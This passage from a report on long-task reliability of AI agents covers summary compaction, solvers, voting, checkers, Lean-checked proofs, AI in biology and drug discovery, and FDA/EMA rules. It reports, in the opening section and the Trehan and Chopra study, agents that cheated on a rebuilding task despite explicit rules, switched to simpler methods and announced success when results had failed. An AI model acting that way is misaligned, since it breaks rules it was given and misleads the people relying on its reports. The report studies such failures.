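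An agent can maintain its score even when its summaries omit rules it was given. The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating, which barred the agent from copying the original program, using the internet or submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the software prompted the model to include constraints. Each summary built on the previous one, so an omitted rule could rarely be recovered. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.7 rules, compared with 0.5 for Opus 4.6. The missing rules can't explain why agents started to cheat in these runs, because the cheating began before the first summary.

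The same thing happened to real users' instructions. In 44 coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Someone who tells an agent not to touch a file should therefore repeat the instruction after a compaction, or have the software copy it word for word into each new context.

### Handing exact steps to a solver

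Some tasks are exact enough for a model to pass to an ordinary program. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured the benefit with a puzzle in which the model rearranges a row of 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's length is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Across 12 models, unaided accuracy fell below 50% at lengths between 19 and 31 swaps. The models solved 17–42% of puzzles longer than 20 swaps by themselves and 76–94% with access to a solver.

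The solver helped far more than any other remedy on these longer puzzles. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, solved 18% of them unaided and 78% with the solver. Encouraging the model to reason for longer raised its score from 18% to 19%, as did further training on 5,000 worked solutions. Telling it how many swaps it needed raised the score to 22%.

The solver found the answer, so the model only had to give it the puzzle and report the result. Models still failed 6–24% of puzzles because of errors in those two steps. The researchers note that the gap is an upper limit on what tools can contribute, because most tools are less perfect than this one. In the document-editing tests, general-purpose tools for handling files and running code made all four models perform slightly worse.

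### Is there an architectural ceiling?

Guo and colleagues argue that the 50% crossing reflects a limit built into transformers. In their account, a model's attention to the current state of the puzzle becomes more diffuse as its reasoning gets longer, so each step is riskier than the one before. For GPT-4o, they fit an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step:

P(no error in d steps) ≈ exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

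The chance of success falls to 50% at about 22 steps, compared with 35 if the error rate stayed at 2%. For a 95% chance of success, GPT-4o could take only two steps.

The curve fits GPT-4o's results well, but the evidence that the architecture causes the errors is weak. The paper estimates that one attention layer of a model like GPT-4o could distinguish about 2^18,425 states, far more than the roughly 2^44 possible orders of a row of 16 items. The researchers therefore attribute the errors to a narrower limit on how much information each step can use, but they have not derived that limit from the architecture. Attention did spread out as the reasoning got longer, but the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors that their theory has to explain.

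The training result comes from one small model and one modest set of examples, so it doesn't rule out that more training would help. Larger models had later crossing points, which the paper links to the width of their networks. But that trend is based on only four models, and total parameter count predicts the crossing points equally well. o3-mini had the latest crossing point, at 31 swaps, ahead of the larger o3. Both ran at medium reasoning effort, so their limits may be higher.

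Results on other tasks are stronger evidence against a fixed ceiling. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the swapping puzzle fell to 50% at 29 steps. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, the same model could add up more than 100 numbers with at least 80% success, and GPT-5 could add up more than 2,000. The puzzle requires a model to track up to 16 positions, while addition requires it to track only a running total. The range of 19 to 31 steps therefore applies only to the tasks and models tested, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.5. Using a solver for exact work is still good advice, whatever causes the errors.

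### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried a much longer task, the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, and solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

The system prompts the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with a move and the new position, which a program inserts into the next prompt. The prompt therefore stays short and doesn't accumulate a history of mistakes. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. Starting afresh from a correct halfway result also brought the error rate back down in Zhao's chains of sums.

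For each move, the program collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, it would stop after the replies A, B, A, A, A, because A then leads B by four votes to one.

Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and every wrong reply gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. Turning each right vote into a wrong one, and each wrong vote into a right one, produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. These are the odds that the vote picks the right answer, which gives

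P(right answer wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The table applies this to a model that gets 99.9% of moves right, roughly the rate for GPT-4.1-mini's shorter replies.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 998,000 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% |

Increasing the lead by one vote multiplies the odds of a correct move by 999, so a task a thousand times as long would need only about one more vote per move, or four instead of three. In general, the votes needed per step grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

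This depends on splitting the work into small pieces. If each reply had to cover 10,000 moves, only about one in 22,000 would be free of errors, even at 99.9% accuracy per move. The system would have to generate a huge number of replies before enough of them agreed.

The program also discards any reply that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular.

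The researchers supplied the procedure, and the puzzle is already divided into moves. A short program could also solve it, so the result matters as a demonstration of error correction. In a small follow-up, the system had to break down multiplication problems by itself. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

### When the votes share an error

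The formula assumes that errors in replies to the same prompt are independent. If they were, an error rate of one in a thousand would mean that the first two replies were both wrong on about one move in the whole task. Meyerson and colleagues found far more such moves when they kept long and malformed replies. Discarding those replies reduced the number.

Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In two wrong replies that the paper prints, the model read a list backwards, treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. The two replies described the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as separate answers. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted them as two votes for the same answer.

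The method can fail because of a single step that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose that on one of the million moves, the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With k = 3, the right answer wins that vote only 23% of the time, so the whole task can't succeed more often than that. Raising k to 10 would cut the chance to under 2%, because a larger k makes the more common answer more likely to win, even when it is wrong. The model's average error rate would still be about 0.1%, so testing a sample of moves would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

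### How a checker changes the arithmetic

A checker can reject an error that most replies share, because it tests the answer itself, while voting only measures whether replies agree. A few lines of code containing the puzzle's rules would reject any move that put disk 13 on top of disk 2, however many votes it had.

An undetected error can ruin the whole result, but if a checker catches the error, the model can retry. If a model gets each step of a 1,000-step task wrong 1% of the time, it will complete the task correctly about once in 23,000 runs without a checker. A perfect check at the end would identify a correct run, but the model would still need about 23,000 complete runs on average to produce one. With a perfect check after every step and a retry after each failure, it would finish the task correctly after about 1,010 attempted steps.

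Real checkers miss some errors. If the checker missed 1 error in 100, about 1 in 10,000 accepted steps would be wrong, and the task would succeed 90% of the time. Computer-checked proofs come close to perfect checking, because a program tests every step against fixed rules.

For retrying to work, the model must also have some chance of getting the step right on another attempt, and the step must be reversible or checked before it takes effect. If the model always fails at a step, the checker still stops the work and shows where the problem is.

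### Work without checkable answers

Much professional work includes steps with no single right answer, such as deciding which experiment to run next or writing the discussion section of a paper. Exact-match voting fails on these steps because two good drafts will hardly ever be identical. Another model could group the drafts by meaning, but it might make the same errors as the model that wrote them. A solver needs an exactly defined problem, and automatic retries need a test for when to stop. The recap is also of limited use, because someone has to notice that the earlier answers were wrong.

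Fresh starts, recitation and history summaries can still be used, because they need only text. They may reduce errors, but they don't show which results are wrong. Their benefits were measured on tasks with known answers, so their value for open-ended work is uncertain.

Open-ended work often contains parts that software can check. In a literature review, for example, a program can confirm that each cited paper exists and that each quotation matches its source, though no program can decide whether the review's conclusion is sensible. A human reviewer can then spend more time on the reasoning.

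## Reports from scientific research and drug discovery

Some of the longest work that language models have completed is in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. In August 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In November, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines. Both proofs are in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a step only if it follows logically from earlier steps. In biology and drug discovery, checking a result usually takes an experiment, which can last weeks and may not settle the question.

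### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and the agents' task was to formalise it, which means rewriting the argument in enough detail for Lean to check. This was an enormous job because a proof written for people skips obvious steps and relies on centuries of published work, most of which nobody had put into Lean. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents took 11 days and produced about six billion tokens. They ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

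Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics or Lean for the run except a one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally suggested priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. They followed a published simplification of Wiles's proof, built on Mathlib (the main library of mathematics in Lean), and adapted 106 files from two earlier formalisation projects.

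People also built the system that kept the work organised. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The work succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, developed with outside collaborators. Prove2Me stores a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on, so an agent can look up which statements are ready to work on without having to keep the whole proof in its context.

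The agents still made many mistakes. On the third day, one agent planned a proof around a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions, and another pointed out the error. On the fourth, an agent noticed that a lemma labelled as a few days' work depended on a theorem labelled as months of work. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Lean would never have accepted a proof of a false statement, but without these checks the agents could have wasted days trying to prove it.

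The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems. If each had a 99.9% chance of being right, with independent errors and no checker, the chance that all were right would be about one in seven trillion. The result is therefore evidence of what unreliable agents can do with a very reliable checker, but little evidence of how long a single agent could work accurately without one.

Anthropic later repeated the exercise without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model finished in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first run and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

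The second team had a head start, though, because its prompt listed 59 intermediate milestones and it received 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Its agents also claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, so general-purpose software replaced Prove2Me for recording progress. The model, the number of agents and the starting material all changed at once, so the two runs can't show how much each contributed to the speed.

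### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Their positions determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. This time there was no known proof to translate. Earlier in 2026, Claude had raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, but Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

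Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his statement and dates the main advances to between 6 October and 16 November. Alpöge thought of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then supplied many of the decisive ideas, including the length of a chain of constructions central to the argument. Near the end, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me".

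This was a long collaboration with an expert, not a long autonomous run. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated work with OpenAI's October release of hundreds of mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt. Nobody has tested whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge's direction.

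An ordinary written version of the proof came to more than 250,000 pages, far too many for referees to read, but the volunteers who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof within a day. The table summarises the four checks in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) and the kind of mistake each one guards against.

| Question | How they checked | Mistake it guards against |
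|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis | Proving something that only resembles it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people built it and got the same raw proof | Missing or broken files |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version | A changed definition hidden in the code |
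| Is every step valid? | Several independently written checkers tested the raw proof | A bug in any one checker |

The first and third checks matter because a valid proof can prove something other than the intended statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that a user can name a complicated statement "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even if it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. Lean also lets users replace its definition of the natural numbers, so a theorem that looks familiar can mean something else.

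Proof checkers can have bugs as well. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a few lines of code that Lean appeared to accept as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the false proof to a function that extracts part of a piece of text. For an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition in Lean returned an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole original. Together, the two results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

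Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days. Even before the fix, anyone who had Lean list the proof's assumptions would have seen an extra one, in effect that the compiler could be trusted. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran this check on Alpöge's proof and found only Lean's three standard assumptions. A second checker, written independently of Lean's own, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on.

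On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, compared with 17 million in the original. It also passed Rubinstein's checks. Most of the original proof was evidently unnecessary, so the length of a model's output is a poor measure of how many steps a task requires.

A valid proof can also leave people with little idea of why the theorem is true. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but it reduces the argument to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

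A human attempt at the same problem shows how much slower it is to check a proof without a formal version. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found apparent problems in it within hours. Mathematicians were still working through the draft after accepting the much longer formal proof.

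### An enzyme system in viral DNA

Biologists have nothing like Lean. Software can confirm that a DNA sequence is in a database, but finding out what the sequence does usually takes laboratory work.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. The company named the system "array-associated reverse transcriptases". Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. These ones occur near repeated stretches of DNA that resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

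In early October, the system's function was still unknown. Its resemblance to CRISPR is a good reason to study it, but doesn't show that it defends bacteria or viruses against anything, or that anyone could use it to edit genes.

The search took about 20,000 hours of agent time, but this doesn't mean that any agent worked reliably for long. One success among the 950 was enough, as with pass@k, provided someone recognised it.

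The dispute over credit is partly about how much people helped. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists", while people did all the laboratory work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told Hunt that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had studied the enzymes for four years and shared its work with Claude.

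Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times.

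A full record of the prompts and searches would show how far Anthropic's scientists had narrowed the problem before the agents began. The overlap weakens the claim that the system was new to science, but if the two groups worked independently, it also makes the pattern more likely to be real.

### Research runs without an exact checker

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, is one of the few whose accuracy over long research runs has been measured. A user provides a dataset and a broad goal, and Kosmos works for up to 12 hours, alternating between analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. A shared store of findings, which they call a world model, keeps its agents working towards the same goal, much as Prove2Me's graph did.

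Independent scientists judged 102 statements from the system's reports and found 79% of them accurate. They rated 86% of statements about data analysis and 82% of statements about the literature accurate, but only 58% of those that combined evidence into an interpretation. If a conclusion needed one statement of each kind and their errors were independent, it would be sound about 41% of the time. The sample was small, and the 58% corresponds to 11 accurate statements out of 19.

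Interpretations are also the hardest statements to check, because deciding whether a correlation supports a proposed mechanism takes expert judgement. When Edison Scientific launched Kosmos, it acknowledged that the system often pursues statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant results, and said it often runs the system several times on the same question.

An earlier study, *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024), found a similar contrast between simple and complex work. It describes a system that takes a dataset through a hypothesis, an analysis and a complete paper, and links the numbers in the text to the code that produced them so readers can trace them. On simple problems, 80–90% of the papers reproduced the findings of published studies without major errors, but on harder problems people had to step in to keep the papers accurate. The models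 are now old. Traceable numbers would still help with newer ones, although a traceable number can still come from an unsuitable analysis.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe their four attempts to have six agents produce a machine-learning paper, from the idea to the finished text. Three attempts failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author.

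Some of the failures resemble those in controlled experiments. The agents lost track of earlier decisions as the project grew, and when the planned method proved difficult, they drifted towards a simpler one. They also announced success when the results had plainly failed. A test suite might miss such a change of method, because the simpler program may run without errors. Four attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show what can go wrong in work that readers otherwise see only as a finished paper.

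### Specialised models and language models in drug discovery

Reports of "AI-discovered drugs" are often about specialised models that predict protein shapes or generate candidate molecules. These models don't have to follow instructions over a long task, so their successes are not evidence that a language model can.

Rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease, is one of the most advanced examples of a drug developed with AI. Insilico Medicine used AI systems to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* that, in a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres in a measure of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The trial was small, and no language model ran the programme from start to finish.

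Language models usually plan the work and operate other tools. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins, describes a workflow in which a general model plans the project, specialised models design the molecules, and an automated laboratory measures them. A failure could come from any of these parts or from how they fit together, so the final result alone doesn't show how reliable the language model was.

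Robin, a system from the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse, linked several steps of this kind. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, proposed helping certain cells in the retina clear away debris, and suggested drugs to test. People ran the experiments on cells, and Robin analysed the results. Its next suggestions included ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which helped cells clear more debris in the laboratory.

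The experiments provided a check between Robin's steps, because a drug that did nothing to the cells could be dropped before the next round. They used only cells in a dish, so finding out whether ripasudil helps patients with macular degeneration requires a clinical trial.

*Towards an AI Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Google's AI co-scientist, which generates many hypotheses and uses agents to criticise, rank and improve them. The system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Experts chose which ones to test, and some of these inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The result therefore reflects the judgement of both the system and the experts.

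The co-scientist also proposed an explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which matched an unpublished finding by a team at Imperial College London. New Scientist later pointed out that the team had given the system one of its earlier papers, which already contained an important part of the answer. As with the enzymes, it is hard to judge a rediscovery without knowing exactly what information the model had.

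In 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude could design protein binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work by binding to something in the body, so designing a binder is an early step towards a medicine. According to Adaptyv Bio, the models were Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside laboratories tested the designs, and that Claude beat human experts on some of the tasks. Binding tests do not measure whether a binder is safe, reaches the right tissue or affects the disease, all of which are needed for a medicine.

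The Next Web also describes a laboratory analysis that Claude wrote up in under 25 minutes, whereas the laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement. This comparison exaggerates the labour saved, because a chemist needs only about 30 minutes to an hour per sample, so most of the four days probably went on waiting or other work.

### Errors in the early steps

Access to specialised tools and databases can make a model much more accurate in biology. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that Biomni, a 2025 agent with such access, was right about 85% of the time when diagnosing patients from a full genome, compared with 5% for Claude 4 Sonnet alone. In ten tests, experts rated Biomni's plans for copying DNA sequences at around 4.5 out of 5, about the same as plans by human experts. A DNA laboratory successfully followed one of the plans. This is stronger evidence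 than the ratings, which indicate only whether a plan looks right to an expert, but it covers a single plan.

Agents can fail at retrieving data, before any difficult reasoning begins. In *Paving the way for agents in biology*, Luebbert (2026) describes a test in which Claude, GPT, Biomni and an agent from Edison had to retrieve genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database. Even the strongest models did not do this consistently well. Virologists use such sequences to design diagnostic tests. If an agent missed some variants of a virus, the diagnostic test might fail to detect them even if every later calculation were correct.

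Luebbert proposes making biological databases easier for agents to use. That could help more than a better reasoning model, and it would let software compare the number of records retrieved with the number that match the request.

Some products now include a checking step. R&D World reports that Claude Science, which Anthropic launched in 2026, has an agent that reviews citations and calculations before the user sees the results. This should catch some mistakes, but not those that the reviewing agent would also make. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, has advised customers not to let Claude write clinical trials and communicate with the US drug regulator without their involvement.

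### Failed runs that nobody publishes

Nearly all of these reports start from a success. Suppose one laboratory's agent solves five of ten problems and another's solves five of 500. If each laboratory publishes only its successes, the two agents look equally good, although one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 1%.

How much unpublished failures matter depends on how the result is checked. A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be valid however many attempts came before it, so unpublished failures would affect only estimates of how often such work succeeds. In data analysis, they also make the published finding less credible. An agent that tests 100 relationships in random data at the usual 5% threshold will find about five "significant" ones, and someone who sees only those five cannot tell that they arose by chance.

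Torres reports 377 mathematical results from OpenAI's October release, while Williams reports 706. Neither total can be used to measure the model's reliability without the number of problems it attempted, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

Selecting outputs before outside review can also inflate apparent success rates. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada and colleagues (2025) report submitting three papers written by their system to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, but the team had picked the three from a larger set, so one in three overstates how often the system produced an acceptable paper.

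Human rescues are harder to count than failed runs because they can be as small as a hint about which idea to pursue. A person may also restart a crashed program or notice that a result makes no sense. Anthropic's accounts of the Fermat proof are more open than most: they mention the failed first attempts, quote some of the staff's instructions and disclose that the later run included 19 automatic reminders to the lead agent. Martin adds that more than half of the team's trial runs with 100 agents on one machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory or other resources. But the accounts don't give the number of failed first attempts, so a reader can't calculate a success rate.

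Surveys avoid part of this problem because they also reach scientists whose attempts led nowhere. In Wiley's *ExplanAItions* survey of about 2,400 researchers (2025), 62% had used AI for research or publishing tasks, up from 45% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share worried about inaccurate or invented output rose from 51% to 64%, perhaps because more researchers had seen such errors themselves. The survey predates the models of 2026, and it can't show how many errors researchers missed.

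## Rules for AI evidence in drug development

A drug that a model helped to find still needs years of testing. Before selling it, the company has to show regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), that the drug is safe and effective and that every batch will meet the same standard. If a model produced some of the evidence, the rules depend on the stage of development and on how heavily the decision relies on the model. In late 2026, the most detailed regulatory texts on AI were still drafts.

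### Discovery

The main American text is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft guidance from January 2025 that makes nonbinding recommendations. It covers models whose output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and explicitly excludes drug discovery. A company that used a system like Robin to choose a drug would not need this framework to justify the choice.

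The exclusion makes sense for patient safety, because later experiments test the molecule regardless of how the company found it. But those experiments can't correct the mistake if a model rejects a good candidate and nobody ever tests it.

The draft also exempts uses that only make work more efficient, such as writing a regulatory submission, provided they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A language model editing a submission could break that condition without anyone noticing if it changed a dose, as models changed details in the delegated-editing tests.

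In writing its guidance, the FDA drew on its experience with more than 500 submissions that included AI between 2016 and 2023, according to its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Nearly all of that period came before language models could do long tasks. The FDA still called the guidance a draft on that page in mid-2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version since. In November, the FDA (2026) described a regulatory framework for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI, as a key priority.

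### Laboratory safety studies

Before anyone takes a new drug, its developer tests it for harmful effects in cells and animals. The FDA draft applies from this stage on and mentions, among other uses, using AI to reduce the number of animal studies. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists another draft, from March 2026, on "new approach methodologies", which are alternatives to animal testing, including computer models.

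Two older sets of rules are legally binding but do not mention AI. The FDA's good laboratory practice regulations, issued in 1978, govern safety studies that support an application to the agency. Laboratories must follow a written protocol, keep their raw data and test the equipment they use to generate or assess data. The electronic-records rule, known as Part 11, dates from 1997 and applies when a company uses electronic systems to keep records that FDA regulations require. The company must validate its system for accuracy, reliability and consistent performance, and log any changes to the records.

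A model that analyses data from a safety study and writes the results into the official record would very probably fall under both sets of rules. It is less clear whether they apply if a scientist uses a model to explore the data, then repeats the analysis with ordinary software. The FDA draft does not settle the question. It says that AI must comply with all applicable requirements, but its examples are rules for clinical trials and manufacturing.

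Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the FDA's drug centre plans guidance on how companies should assure the quality of AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations. This guidance may help only in part, because the description does not mention laboratory safety studies.

### Clinical trials and the seven steps

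Under the FDA draft, a model is credible only for a particular context of use, meaning the question it helps answer and the role of its output in the decision.

How much evidence a company needs depends on the model's risk, which combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, whether or not a model contributed to that decision. The FDA adapted these ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

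The draft illustrates the first three of its seven steps with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify people who can safely go home.

1. **Define the question.** Which participants have a low enough risk to go home after a dose?
2. **Define the context of use.** The model predicts each person's risk from laboratory results and other information collected before the dose. Its prediction alone decides who stays.
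3. **Assess the risk.** Model influence is high because nothing else informs the decision. The consequence is also high, because someone could have the reaction at home without proper treatment. The overall risk is therefore high.

The FDA's example stops there because the right tests depend on the project's details. The other four steps might go as follows, using invented numbers.

4. **Plan the tests.** The company describes the model, its training data and how it will measure performance. It sets aside records from a separate trial with 1,000 participants, 50 of whom had the reaction.
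5. **Carry out the plan.** The model classes 48 of those 50 people as high risk, along with 350 of the 950 who had no reaction. It would have sent 602 people home, including two who went on to have the reaction.
6. **Report the results.** The model detected 96% of the people who had the reaction. With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 99.5%. The company also reports any departures from the plan, such as leaving out patients with missing blood tests.
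7. **Decide whether the model is adequate.** The company or the FDA may conclude that the evidence is too weak for such a high-risk use.

If so, the company can test the model more rigorously, improve it with more data, add safeguards, choose another kind of model or change the context of use. It can also reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. For example, it might send people home only if a separate blood test also indicated low risk. The reaction would be just as dangerous, but the decision would no longer depend on the model alone.

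The draft says that if a doctor reviewed the model's decisions instead, the company should test the doctor and the model together. Testing only the model would not show whether the doctor caught its mistakes or approved everything.

A general-purpose language model would make the fourth step harder. The draft asks companies using a pre-trained model to specify its training data, where applicable. Developers of leading closed models do not publish this information in full, so a company may be unable to show that the model had never seen the test cases, especially if they came from published studies.

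A developer might also replace the model halfway through a two-year trial. Under the draft, companies may have to repeat some of the steps after a change, depending on how much it affects performance. Companies could avoid this by using the same version throughout, but only if the developer continued to offer it.

European rules for trials are less detailed. EMA official Florian Lasch described the agency's reflection paper on AI as "focused on principles, rather than on specific recommendations", according to Pink Sheet's *EMA’s AI Principles Intended To Be ‘Flexible & Long Lasting’*. EMA's *Summary notes* refer to guidance on AI in clinical development that is still in preparation. The EU's AI Act will add little detail, since most uses of AI in developing and making medicines fall outside its requirements for high-risk systems, as Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding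 Principles* (2026) points out.

### The joint principles

In January 2026, the two agencies published ten shared principles. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) applies to AI that generates or analyses evidence in laboratory studies, trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval, but it does not list drug discovery either.

The ASCO Post's *Regulatory Agencies Establish Principles of Good AI Use in Drug Development* lists the first four principles as human-centred design, a risk-based approach, adherence to standards and a clear context of use. The EMA has therefore endorsed two of the main ideas in the FDA's draft. Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice* gives "GxP" as an example of the relevant standards. The term covers good-practice rules for laboratories, trials and manufacturing, which supports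 the view that good laboratory practice applies to AI. But FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* describes the ten principles as something developers "can consider", so they create no new legal duty.

### Manufacturing

The FDA's second example concerns Drug B, an injectable medicine sold in vials. An AI system checks images of every vial for the correct fill volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. However, the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, which keeps the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

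Europe may be stricter. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectors, have proposed adding *Annex 22* to the European rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). In critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, an AI model would have to stay unchanged during use and always produce the same output from the same input. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In other manufacturing work, a qualified person would have to make sure that their output was suitable.

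Setting a language model's temperature to zero would not make it acceptable under this rule, because the draft excludes language models by name and their results can vary between runs even at that setting.

The final version may not keep the ban. The EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* says responses to the 2025 consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing. Experts presented evidence to the agency at the end of June 2026. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reported that the text was still a draft. It had received about 1,300 comments, and the EMA expected to finish it by the end of the year.

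The draft lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but the company must then monitor how consistently that person performs. Reviewing each output may not be enough, as shown by a case that the consultant Sachin Bhandari, who wrote the article, describes. A European drug company used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When the company compared several months of ratings, it found that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high risk, although some should have been.

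The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool did not find words from that data, such as "sterile", it gave a low or medium rating. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

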